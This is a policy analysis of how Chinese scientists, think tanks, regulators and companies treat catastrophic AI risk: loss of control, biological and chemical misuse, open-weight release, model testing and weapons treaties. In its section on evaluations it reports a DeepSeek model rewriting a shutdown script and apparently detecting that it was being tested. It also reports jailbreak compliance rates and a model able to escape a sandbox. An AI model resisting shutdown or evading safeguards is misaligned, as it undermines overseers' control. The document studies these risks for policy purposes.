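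Other senior scientists have changed their emphasis over time. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* follows three of them, mostly through Chinese-language speeches and articles. In 2022, Zhang Bo, a founder of AI research at Tsinghua, dismissed the idea of people using AI to create weapons and considered deepfake fraud a more pressing danger. He has since warned of "catastrophic consequences" if AI develops a will of its own. He is chief scientist of a company that sells AI security products, which gives him a commercial reason to stress such risks.

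Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, signed the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the largest models. He later said that the answer to a sharp spear was a stronger shield, not a blunter spear. Logogram points out that his academy has produced relatively little safety research. Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, argues that safety should advance at the same rate as capability. His laboratory has one of the country's largest safety research groups, which is better evidence of conviction than Huang's more dramatic statements.

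### Why CAICT ranks loss of control lower

CAICT, a state think tank under the industry ministry, gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority in a report of 24 November 2025. According to AI Safety in China, the report ranked risks by how severe the harm would be, how likely it is, and how mature the technology is. Loss of control over human-level AI scored very high on severity but low on near-term likelihood and maturity. Data leaks from chatbots in some industries ranked higher, at medium priority, because they are likely and the technology already exists, although the harm is fairly small.

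Whether this makes sense depends on how the three scores combine. Suppose a data leak is certain and does 1 unit of harm, while a catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing a million units. The expected harm from the catastrophe is then 1,000 times that from the leak. A method that treats low likelihood as roughly cancelling high severity hides this difference.

CAICT could answer that the 1 in 1,000 figure is invented, and that a regulator can act on leaks today but has no proven way to control a machine that doesn't exist yet. CAICT did call for long-term monitoring and technical preparation, so the low priority it gives to action now doesn't mean it thinks the danger is imaginary.

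The November report didn't discuss CBRN misuse, which surprised the newsletter AI Safety in China because CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had earlier stressed the importance of the issue. CAICT observed that foreign safety tests focus on frontier risks and malicious intent, while Chinese tests focus on whether models comply with the country's laws, policies and values.

In January 2026 CAICT published a separate guide for industry, *人工智能安全治理研究报告（2025年）*, which gives AI's use in biochemical weapons, along with job losses to AI, as an example of an event whose probability is hard to calculate. That is true, but it is a better reason to measure how much AI helps people make such weapons than to say no more about them. In its closing passage, CAICT places AI that surpasses human intelligence in the distant future. Earlier in the guide, though, it writes that research on superintelligence is moving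 from theory into early practice, cites an October 2025 statement by scientists on the huge potential risks, and describes experiments in which models resisted being shut down.

ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* links the guide's four authors to CAICT, an industry alliance, the industry ministry and the Ministry of Public Security, so the guide's views may extend beyond one think tank. Its low ranking for loss of control may already be out of date, because CAICT has since added frontier risks to its safety benchmark and the CAC now treats extreme loss of control as an emerging risk. If the danger was ranked low because it seemed unlikely in the near term, these changes would be a reason to reconsider the ranking.

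The Chinese literature also has no established definition of "loss of control" for AI, according to CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025). In ordinary Chinese, the term can mean that a machine fails to work as people intended or that people can no longer direct it. A faulty chatbot fits the first meaning, so an official who promises to prevent loss of control may only be promising to prevent faults of that kind.

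### An AI "Chernobyl"

A paper from the Central Party School, which trains senior officials, takes almost the opposite approach to CAICT's. *From second-order prevention to fourth-order avoidance* (Weng, 2025) uses the 1986 Chernobyl accident as a metaphor for an extreme AI disaster. Weng Chunlu argues that ordinary risk management covers only how a danger develops and what harm it does. He would add a stage before these to examine the AI system that creates the danger, and a stage after them to stop the damage from passing to later generations.

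Where CAICT marks a risk down for being unlikely, Weng wants planners to treat the worst case as certain to happen. He has in mind an AI that breaks out of human control and goes on getting worse. His remedies include:

- a physical cut-off for critical systems that doesn't depend on their software
- monthly audits of high-risk models, such as those that can write their own code
- a deposit from the owners of robots, in proportion to the damage the machines could do
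- lifelong liability for developers
- a power to freeze certain functions of similar systems worldwide when any region detects an extreme danger

The worldwide freeze is the least realistic of these, because governments would have to let outsiders switch off their systems, and it couldn't stop copies of an open-weight model from running on private computers. Weng ends by suggesting that a few people should live entirely apart from AI so that it can't learn how they think, an idea he takes from the science fiction novel *The Three-Body Problem*.

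Weng was a doctoral student when he wrote the paper, and it isn't a Party position. But the academic journal *China Soft Science* published it, and a state research grant on national security law supported it, which indicates that a student at the Party's own school can discuss such a disaster openly. Weng writes about accidents and machines that escape control, and doesn't examine terrorists who use AI to make weapons.

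The London signatories also cited Chernobyl, warning that one catastrophe could destroy public trust in a whole industry. This argument may persuade Chinese officials more easily than talk of extinction does, because it presents safety as a way to protect growth. Vice Premier Ding made the same appeal with his comparison to a car's brakes.

Some legal scholars want the state to have an emergency power over AI. Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences argues that the State Council should have legal authority to suspend the development or use of particular high-risk AI systems. AI Safety in China reports that he rejects the idea of developing AI first and regulating it later, and wants strict conditions on the suspension power so that it isn't abused. He also admits that Chinese lawyers disagree about whether the country needs a general AI law now.

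### Is AI like a nuclear weapon?

Zheng Lefeng, a doctoral researcher at CISS, argues in the Tsinghua collection that the world can't simply copy its nuclear rules for AI. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty binds states, but in practice the system around it also keeps bombs away from terrorists. Governments guard nuclear materials closely and answer for the laboratories and companies on their territory, and the main nuclear powers agree that nuclear terrorism is unacceptable. AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium, and models, computing power and data are spread through ordinary commerce, so Zheng sees no way to contain the danger with simple limits on numbers or materials.

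Zheng takes the danger seriously and keeps the word "non-proliferation", but wants it to mean preventing the most dangerous uses of AI rather than restricting who has the technology. That meaning also suits China, which objects to controls that would deny it advanced AI.

Sun's essay in the same collection takes the opposite view. It proposes multilateral export controls on highly capable models and key equipment, and would borrow from an American scheme for vetting trusted foreign buyers. Which view is right depends on whether a dangerous ability requires something scarce. Training a leading model takes thousands of advanced chips, but running a published copy takes far fewer. Export controls on chips can therefore limit who builds the most capable models, but they do little to stop a terrorist from downloading one, and Zheng has the better argument for that case.

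Lu instead uses the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out ozone-damaging chemicals, as a model, while Qi uses public health, where laboratories and governments share early warnings of disease. The ozone treaty worked partly because few companies made the chemicals and they could switch to substitutes. Early warning is easier to copy, and rivals could start sharing warnings without first agreeing on a treaty.

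### Suspicion of American motives

Chinese experts who distrust American policy make several claims, only some of which cast doubt on the danger. Liu Yanhong, a legal scholar whom Weng cites, sees American AI itself as the threat, and warned in 2023 that foreign systems such as ChatGPT could bring ideological infiltration and digital hegemony. A July 2026 report by Yao Xu and colleagues at Fudan University puts development first, emphasises great-power rivalry and export controls, and treats open-source AI as a public good. On that view, restricting open models would deprive poorer countries of something useful.

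Sun writes that current export controls mostly serve the aim of winning a technology race, but adds that they may still keep powerful models from people whom nobody has identified. None of the six Tsinghua authors argues that Americans invented the danger of misuse, whereas the foreign ministry alleges fearmongering and the *Global Times* describes a Cold War playbook. Think tanks within Fudan also differ, as another Fudan report from the same month, by Yang Qingfeng and colleagues, treats superintelligence as an existential risk.

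### The biosecurity specialists

Most of the Chinese scholars who have written prominently about AI and biological weapons study international relations or law rather than biology. Xiao Xi, a dean at Jilin University, gives one of the more detailed accounts. According to AI Safety in China, she argues that models with their safeguards removed can make it easier to obtain or reconstruct dangerous biological material. She complains that no binding treaty deals with AI and biology and that the Biological Weapons Convention has no means of verification. She also wants developing countries to have better access to biological databases that matter for safety, and expects AI to improve early warning of outbreaks.

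Those last two aims may conflict with the London statement, whose signatories want to limit access to the most dangerous biological datasets to vetted users. Vetting that admitted qualified researchers from poorer countries could resolve this conflict, but someone would have to decide who qualifies, and Chinese officials already suspect that such decisions follow American interests.

Biosecurity specialists at Tianjin University are best known abroad for the 2021 Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, which they wrote with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies. Under the ten principles, scientists and their institutions should consider possible misuse from the design of a project to the publication of its results. The guidelines predate ChatGPT and are for people who work in the life sciences, not for companies that build chatbots.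 A ministry could extend the same duties to a team that trains an AI model for biology, since that team also decides what to study and what to publish.

### How expert ideas reach officials

Chinese experts reach policymakers in several ways. Some are personal advisers. Xue Lan of Tsinghua, for example, advises the State Council and chaired the science ministry's advisory body that published AI ethics norms in 2021. Singer and colleagues note that these norms called for AI to be "always under human control" five years before Xi used almost the same words in Shanghai. Ministries also commission research from institutes such as CISS, which has taken on projects for the foreign, science and finance ministries. Other experts help to draft technical documents, including the AI Safety Governance Frameworks.

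CnAISDA grew out of this group. Singer and colleagues trace it to the months after Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes in November 2023. Several Chinese scientists expressed enthusiasm for a Chinese institute at a Beijing conference in June 2024, and rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai then seemed to compete for the role. The government backed a coalition rather than choosing between them. The coalition launched in Paris in February 2025, with its address and telephone number at Tsinghua.

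The network's membership reflects a compromise. It includes safety researchers, but also an industrial development centre under the industry ministry that has little record in AI. Singer and colleagues suggest the centre may be there to speak for economic growth. They think the experts are sincere about catastrophic risk, but that the government backed the network mainly because it wanted a place in the international discussion. They also see Xi's April 2025 call for early warning and emergency response as a possible sign of influence.

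Experts can have access to official platforms without influencing policy, as the World Internet Conference of November 2025 shows. At this event, which the CAC organises, an expert committee released *为人类共同福祉构建全球人工智能安全与治理体系*, a report on frontier AI. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences led the work with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, and about 40 specialists contributed. They warned of misuse in CBRN and missile fields and of AI that escapes control as it approaches superintelligence. They proposed joint restrictions on sensitive uses, shared early warning, and United Nations emergency procedures for suspending risky experiments and halting the use of a model.

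The regulator had given these experts a prominent platform. Yet AI Safety in China found that the official accounts of the opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI and didn't address its safety. The experts had referred to risks that threaten "human survival and development", and TC260 used the same phrase in its framework ten months later. The experts may have influenced the drafters, or both groups may have taken the phrase from an earlier official text.

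Shared wording is weak evidence that experts influence officials, since both gain by borrowing each other's phrases. Stronger evidence would be a rule that the experts asked for and an economic ministry opposed. No such rule on biological or chemical misuse is known. Xue, Yao and Zeng can make their case to senior people, but those people also hear from ministries and companies that want faster growth.

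### Whose views travel

Foreign readers see an unusual sample of Chinese opinion. Qi's and Zheng's essays first appeared on the Brookings website, the whole Tsinghua collection followed meetings with Western institutions, and the best-known scientists are those who sign statements with Western colleagues. People who worry about catastrophe are more likely to attend meetings about it, so their views are probably overrepresented in this sample.

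A hypothetical example shows how much this can mislead foreign observers. If 20 out of 100 Chinese experts were seriously worried about catastrophe, and 40% of the worried experts and 10% of the others went to international meetings, eight worried experts and eight others would attend. A foreigner at these meetings would conclude that half of China's experts were worried, when the true share was a fifth.

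The worried experts may still be sincere despite this bias. Logogram points out that most of the speeches and articles it collected were in Chinese, for Chinese audiences, and that nobody promoted them abroad. Experts in China avoid openly contradicting the Party, but they have room to say what they think on questions the leadership hasn't settled. The likelihood of an AI-assisted attack still seems to be one of those questions.

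The sample probably misses some of the experts whose views matter most on biological and chemical weapons, because military scientists, police specialists and the biologists who advise ministries on pathogens seldom publish their advice or discuss it at foreign conferences. They might be more worried than Yao or less worried than CAICT, and they could have more influence on the officials who would have to write a test.

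## What tests of Chinese models and their open release reveal

Chinese companies have published most of the strongest AI models that anyone can download, and the government is not known to have blocked any release over biological or chemical risk. Testers in China, the United States and Britain have found that these models contain extensive knowledge of biology and chemistry, and that their safeguards often fail when someone deliberately tries to bypass them. No published test is known to have measured how much a Chinese model would help someone carry out a biological or chemical attack.

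### Ability, refusal and uplift

Good tests score a model's ability separately from its willingness to help. SecureBio, an American biosecurity nonprofit, measures willingness with 542 prompts that experts sorted into three levels of risk. It counts how many hazardous prompts a model refuses and how many harmless ones it answers, because a model that refused everything would be safe but useless. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) followed models from ten developers for a month and found that most scores stayed flat, but the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%. A refusal score for a model on a company's own servers can therefore be out of date within weeks.

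A user who keeps trying to get past a model's safeguards may eventually succeed, even if each attempt is unlikely to work. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports a 6.2% chance that a single attempt to trick Google's closed Gemini 4 Neon into helping with a biological weapon will succeed. If every attempt had that chance independently of the others, a user who made 20 attempts would succeed at least once about 72% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and a company can ban a persistent user from a model it hosts, but it can't stop someone from running a downloaded model on their own computer.

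High scores for ability are easy to misread too, because an attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as knowledge, and has to avoid getting caught. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a private set of biology questions on which people with doctorates score 40% to 50% on average. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best models now outperform such experts at answering open questions and writing laboratory protocols.

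If an attack has four stages and a novice has a 50% chance of completing each, the novice has about a 6% chance of completing all four. A model that raises two of those chances to 90% raises the overall chance to about 20%. If one of the other two stages is instead laboratory work at which the novice succeeds only 1% of the time, the same model raises the overall chance from about 0.1% to 0.4%. The chance of success more than triples in both cases, but a government could reasonably worry much more about the first.

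Trials that measure uplift directly are slow and expensive, so most testers use question sets. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* adds that developers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats, which makes their results on biological risk hard to compare.

### Tests by the Shanghai laboratory and Concordia AI

The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory tested leading models in seven risk areas in 2025, using a framework it had written with Concordia AI. A "red line" marks an intolerable danger and a "yellow line" gives early warning. Under the framework, developers should suspend development or release of a model that crosses a red line. A model that crosses only the yellow line needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. No model crossed a red line, but the laboratory could not rule out that most had crossed the yellow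 line in biology and chemistry.

This result is awkward for a country that favours open models, because the laboratory's own rules call for controlled deployment of a model in the yellow zone, and a company can't control deployment once it has posted the model for download. The laboratory said it would need more detailed study to be sure about biology and chemistry. In its next round of tests, in early 2026, it used 17 harder hacking scenarios and found that contaminating as little as 1% to 5% of a model's data could make the model dishonest in unrelated areas. It updated five of the risk areas in that round, but not biology or chemistry.

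Concordia AI tests models more regularly through its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which covers cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* introduced the first report, which covered the third quarter of 2025 and models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. In its report for the first quarter of 2026, Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. It launched version 2.0 of the platform in Shanghai on 19 July 2026, and in August it announced that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold.

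A risk index can rise even as safeguards improve. A simple index might multiply a model's dangerous ability by the share of harmful requests that get past its safeguards. If ability doubles from 40 to 80 while that share falls from 50% to 40%, the index still rises from 20 to 32. The new version of the platform may also have changed the tests, which would account for part of the rise. Because the platform covers developers around the world, its overall trends don't show how Chinese models in particular are doing.

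The most detailed public test of a single Chinese model is Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), published on 26 November. DeepSeek commissioned and paid for it, but agreed the fee in advance and had no power to change the findings. Concordia AI compared the model with an earlier DeepSeek version, OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol and two Chinese rivals, Z.ai's GLM 5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3. It tested DeepSeek's model both with and without guardrails, the extra filters that a company runs on its own servers. The main findings were:

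- On some biological benchmarks the model did better than the human baseline. Concordia AI thought it might lower the knowledge barrier for certain dual-use tasks.
- It knew a lot of chemistry but was not the best of the tested models at advanced reasoning or knowledge of hazardous compounds.
- It showed little ability to copy itself, improve itself or act secretly for long periods.
- When a test called for it to shut down, it rewrote the shutdown script in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them.
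- Under attacks that adapted to its defences, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100.

Concordia AI concluded that the model's dangerous abilities were below those of both the best closed and the best open-weight models in every area. That is reassuring about DeepSeek but less so about open models in general, since a stronger open model was already available in each area, presumably from another Chinese company. The shutdown result may not hold outside testing, because Concordia AI often saw signs that the model had detected the test on that benchmark.

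The most important result for weapons is that the guardrails raised the model's resistance to attack by between 18.2 and 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. People who download the weights don't get these guardrails, so they don't get DeepSeek's best protection against biological misuse. The real gap in protection may be even wider, because Concordia AI tested the model through DeepSeek's interface, as a customer would, and did not retrain a copy to remove its remaining refusals.

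### Government tests

ChinAI describes CAICT's July 2025 assessment of how safely 15 models write code. Two of the models were from DeepSeek, nine from Alibaba's Qwen series and four from Zhipu, now known abroad as Z.ai. CAICT judged two of the models high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable". These ratings don't measure whether a model would help someone work with a pathogen.

CAICT found that the rate of harmful answers from one unnamed Chinese reasoning model rose by 200% under attacks designed to induce them. CAICT and the financial technology company Ant Group also found sensitive content in 6% of the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1. Most of CAICT's published results are anonymous. This probably helps it recruit companies, which take part voluntarily, but it also means that customers can't avoid the worst model and foreign governments can't check the findings. The 2026 round,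 which CAICT scheduled for June and July, included tests of coding, smartphones and AI agents.

In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, reported that a common jailbreak got DeepSeek's R1-0528 to comply with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. These figures measure how often the models complied and don't show how useful their answers were. Chinese officials have reason to distrust CAISI's tests, because the Commerce Department also runs the chip export controls that Beijing resents. But Concordia AI, which is based in Beijing, also found that DeepSeek's safety scores fell sharply under attack.

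More recent Chinese models have been catching up in capability faster than in safeguards. In an evaluation covered by The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind the best American models in capability but far behind them in safety. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July 2026 AISI estimate that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at cyberattacks.

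Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026 and restricted it to selected organisations, mainly because of its hacking skills but also amid warnings that such a model could lower the barriers to biological weapons. Nobody has published a comparable estimate of how far open models lag in biology, and the lag could be longer or shorter than four to seven months. If it were about the same, open models would match the biological capabilities of systems like Mythos between August and November 2026.

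### From shared promises to company thresholds

Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed a set of AI safety commitments in December 2024 through an industry alliance linked to CAICT. They promised to test their models for dangers, maintain safety teams and be open about what their systems can and can't do. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) discussed these promises alongside the rapid rise in Chinese capabilities, noting that DeepSeek and Moonshot had just released models to compete with OpenAI's o1. The commitments carry no penalties, and a company could keep most of them without testing for biological or chemical misuse.

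For the next two years outsiders could see little of what the companies did. In December 2025 METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI, listed twelve companies with published policies on severe risks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, and none was Chinese. DeepSeek and Alibaba didn't answer the survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine companies. Elon Musk's xAI and the French company Mistral didn't answer either, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Some Chinese companies had become more open, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave Z.ai credit for sharing more about how it assesses risks.

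Some Chinese companies may test their models without publishing the results. In September 2025 the South China Morning Post, citing unnamed sources, reported that DeepSeek had quietly evaluated its models for frontier risks. DIGITIMES quoted Sarah Sun of the AI Governance Exchange, a Singapore nonprofit, who said that American companies publish such assessments partly to raise money, whereas Chinese companies keep quiet to avoid damaging market confidence while the authorities are watchful. If she is right, the lack of published tests reflects commercial and political incentives more than how much the companies know.

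The companies became more cautious in the autumn of 2026. In September Z.ai began releasing GLM-5.3 in stages, and by 22 October the weights were public. By mid-October ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had a new safety department, but the company isn't known to have given it the power to delay a product.

On 24 October Moonshot announced that it had limited Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability by removing cyber-related data from its training, while keeping its general coding skills. ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) quotes the company's aim of not releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Removing such data protects an open model better than training it to refuse, as does the filtering of weapons data that TC260 recommends, but a determined user could still retrain the model on hacking data. In April the scientists at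 the London dialogue had asked open-weight developers to remove dangerous biological data too, but Moonshot isn't known to have done so.

MiniMax went further in December with its M4 model. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026) reports that the company found M4 could break some published encryption schemes, escape a sandbox and attack MiniMax's own infrastructure. MiniMax restricted some capabilities in the public version and planned to offer them only to a limited set of approved research institutions in China. This protects the public from a hacking tool, but also gives those institutions an ability that foreigners can't get.

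### DeepSeek's tiers

DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its risk policy on 3 December 2026. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) calls it China's first frontier risk policy designed for open-weight release. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. A model that DeepSeek has approved for its own website needs a separate approval before the company can publish the weights. DeepSeek will test every such model without the server's guardrails and place it in one of three tiers for each risk:

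| Tier | Ability in that risk area | Main conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The usual safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | An analysis against red lines, measures to reduce the risk, and approval by the ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | Committee approval and a documented safety margin below the red lines |

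DeepSeek's red lines draw on the framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, so experts' ideas have reached the rules of a major company. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, reports that the ethics committee has at least seven members from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and can bring in outside experts. The people who evaluate a model must be independent of those who manage its release, but both groups work for DeepSeek.

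The tiers depend on what others have already released. Suppose the strongest open model scores 60 on a scale of dangerous ability, so that a new model at 69 is L2. If a rival then publishes a model that scores 70, the model at 69 falls to L1 and no longer needs the committee's approval, although it is as dangerous as before. DeepSeek could fairly reply that a terrorist would download the stronger model. That is a good argument for one company acting alone, but if every developer used it, each release would make the next one easier to justify, and only the red lines would stop the process. DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numbers for the red lines and hasn't promised to publish the full analysis.

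Based on Concordia AI's results, V4 Pro 0813 would have been rated L1 in every area, and DeepSeek could have released it under the ordinary procedure. The policy will matter more when DeepSeek next has a model that leads the field.

It isn't clear how much of this policy reflects the wishes of the Chinese government. DeepSeek's four risks are almost the same as the four in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which also uses the phrase "systemic risk". A company that wants European customers has a commercial reason to write such a policy, whether or not the Chinese government wants one. Liu also notes that we don't yet know whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with profit.

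### Safeguards on released weights

A company that hosts a model can train it to refuse dangerous requests, filter questions and answers, and watch for suspicious accounts. If the company publishes the weights, only the trained refusals carry over, because they are part of the weights. A user who can alter the weights can often remove those refusals easily.

DeepSeek and Moonshot argue that open weights also help defenders. The argument is convincing for cybersecurity, where a defender can use the same skills as an attacker to find a security flaw and fix it before anyone exploits it. It is less convincing for biology. A model that helps someone make a pathogen may also help someone else design a vaccine, but the vaccine must be tested in trials and manufactured before it protects anybody.

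*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes that developers open a model only when credible evidence shows that they can reduce its risks. A company would therefore need that evidence before release, whereas in China release has so far been the default unless somebody finds a reason to delay it. The filing rules don't change that default, since they exempt models that a company only posts for download. According to Zhang Linghan's account, which ChinAI cites, China's regulation of frontier AI doesn't require regular adversarial testing and relies mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government".

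### What Beijing gains from openness

China has benefited from open models. Many Chinese laboratories started by building on Llama, an open model from the American company Meta, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*. The Chinese state then supported open release, though without guaranteeing that its support would last. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* lists three benefits since then: DeepSeek showed that China was closer to the United States than many people had thought, Alibaba's Qwen models brought Chinese technology into use around the world, and China appears generous while American companies keep even their older models closed.

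Osaji argues in *China Is Running a Different AI Race* (2026) that Beijing wants to lead through adoption and doesn't think it needs the most powerful model. Cheap models that people can run without a Chinese cloud provider suit that aim, although they are harder to make money from. Chinese academics have debated whether open models are global public goods, a question that Tsinghua CISS's *Beyond Kimi K3* (2026) takes up.

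Xi personally supports the policy of open release. Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July 2026, and within a day it had overtaken Anthropic's Fable 5 on a widely watched coding leaderboard. The next day Xi told the Shanghai conference to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). An official who wanted to block the next open model would have had to argue against what Xi had just said.

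These benefits make open release a better guide to Beijing's tolerance for risk than anything in the technical frameworks. China would lose customers, influence and prestige by holding back a leading model, so if the government did so because of biological or chemical risk, that would be strong evidence that it takes the risk seriously. Most of the recent measures are weaker evidence, because companies adopted them and the state gave up nothing. A short delay before the weights come out is also weak evidence, since a company may want time to earn money from its hosted version.

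A restriction would be evidence of the state's concern only if the government imposed it, through an order, a licence or a required test, and did so because of danger to the public rather than competition or political content. A private instruction to a company would also qualify, but outsiders might never hear of it. Moonshot announced its cyber limits about a week after the government proposed its own controls on AI hacking tools, so it may have been responding to official pressure.

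### The October export control draft

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. The draft would ban exports of AI technology for generating and mutating malicious software, and restrict exports of tools that use AI to find vulnerabilities. One reason the ministries gave was the risk of attacks on critical infrastructure, defence industries and core government systems. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) adds that companies must register certain exports in advance until the list is final.

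The draft export controls have wide exemptions. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), they cover the deployment of restricted models overseas but not access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. They exempt technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, and simplify licensing for other open-source exports. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable. Concordia AI wrote in its newsletter that the controls were "not the end of open weight".

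A foreigner could therefore still use a restricted Chinese model through a website and download any model whose weights are already public. The simpler licence for new open-source releases would let officials examine some models before the weights go abroad. They could ask about biological misuse at that point, but the ministries aren't known to have said that they will. These are export controls, so they would not restrict who can use a model inside China.

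The draft has motives besides safety. Much of its list would also make sense if the government wanted only to keep its best technology at home. In July, days after Kimi K3 appeared, *China weighs stricter AI and chip export curbs* (Yang, 2026) reported that Beijing was considering tighter controls on AI and semiconductor technology as competition with the United States grew. Those plans also covered foreign purchases of Chinese technology start-ups, which have little to do with terrorism.

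Beijing also quickly reassured the industry. Nine days after the proposal, Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, reported that state media had said DeepSeek and MiniMax could take their models abroad. An account linked to the state broadcaster added that companies could continue their commercial plans "as usual".

### Accepted risk or small risk

One explanation for China's open releases is that the government knows the danger and accepts it. TC260 warned in 2025 and 2026 that users could misuse open models, and it has warned about AI and biological weapons since 2024. Tech Policy Press concludes from the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 that officials did not regard their open distribution as an unacceptable risk. On this reading, the leadership has decided that large and immediate gains outweigh a small chance of disaster.

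The other explanation is that officials think today's models add little to what an attacker could already do. They could point to the lack of any known attack, the practical difficulty of laboratory work, and China's controls on pathogens and dangerous chemicals. In January 2026, CAICT still described the probability of AI-assisted biochemical weapons as hard to calculate. A government that holds this view would not see itself as reckless, and might change course if the evidence changed. Mark Witzke, a researcher at the University of California San Diego, told Shen (2026) that as open models approach the cyber and biological risks of Mythos, China may decide, as the United States has, that they are too dangerous to release.

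The government's response to cyber risk fits the second explanation better. Mythos appeared in April, Chinese officials described it as a threat in September, and by October the ministries had proposed controls on AI hacking tools. When the government sees a danger as concrete and close, it can act within months, even if that somewhat hurts its companies. It hasn't done anything similar for biology, although a pandemic could harm China at least as badly as a cyberattack. The simplest explanation is that officials don't think the biological danger is close. But cyber controls also protect the state's networks and keep useful tools away from rivals, so they had supporters that biological controls might lack.

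It is also possible that nobody with the authority to decide has considered the question. The laboratories that can test a model have no power over its release, the CAC's filing system doesn't cover downloads, and the commerce ministry looks only at exports, so a model can reach the public without any official judging that its biological risk is acceptable. This seems at least as likely as a deliberate choice by the leadership, and outsiders could not tell the two apart.

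Open release is risky even if officials are right that current models provide little uplift. Someone could later make a model more useful by combining it with better software or retraining it on new data, and the government couldn't withdraw it by then. There is also little published evidence that current uplift is small. The Shanghai AI Laboratory couldn't rule out that most models had passed its warning line, and Concordia AI found possible help with some dual-use tasks. Officials would learn far more from a trial comparing novices who used an unguarded Chinese model with novices who worked without it. If the trial found substantial uplift and the releases continued, it would be hard to argue that Beijing had simply underestimated the danger.

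## What China does in the biological and chemical weapons treaties

China says it has received more chemical weapons inspections than any other country, and it has long asked for inspections under the biological weapons treaty, which has none. It has voted against letting chemical weapons inspectors decide which government carried out an attack. Both treaties are much older than concerns about AI, so there is a longer record of how Beijing treats its promises about biological and chemical weapons.

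### Yearly reports and the missing protocol

China joined the BWC in 1984 and has submitted a report every year since 1989, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2026). These reports cover disease outbreaks, high-security laboratories, laws, biodefence research, scientific publications and vaccine plants. Many members skip years, so China deserves some credit for reporting regularly. But nobody checks the contents, and each government may keep its report from the public.

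The protocol that the United States rejected in 2001 would have added compulsory declarations and visits to laboratories. Washington argued that it wouldn't catch cheats and would expose biodefence work and company secrets. China took part in the talks and says it regretted their failure. In a white paper, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (State Council Information Office, 2025), the government again called for a legally binding protocol "with an effective verification mechanism" and supported a new global agency for biological arms control and biosecurity.

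China also has a commercial interest in this position, because a stronger treaty could bring it easier access to technology as well as inspections of its rivals. Article X of the BWC encourages members to share biological equipment and know-how for peaceful purposes, and China has used it to argue against Western limits on exporting them. In 2016 China and Pakistan proposed combining export controls with international cooperation in a single arrangement. In the white paper, the government complains that "a handful of countries" hold back developing nations in the name of non-proliferation.

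### The working group in Geneva

BWC members broke a 21-year deadlock in 2022 by setting up a working group on strengthening the convention. Verification is one of the group's seven topics. The group decides by consensus, so any member can block the result. China said in a paper to the group that a verification mechanism is the most effective way to ensure compliance, and it wants the discussions to lead back to formal negotiations.

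Progress has been slow. By February 2026, members had agreed that their 2027 review conference should create another group to discuss compliance and verification, according to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), one of a series of daily reports by the independent analyst Richard Guthrie. The United States wanted that group to concentrate on Articles I and II, which ban biological weapons and require members to destroy any they have. Many delegations resisted, some because they wanted verification to cover Article X as well. China's calls to strengthen the convention "in all its aspects" put it closer to those delegations than to the United States.

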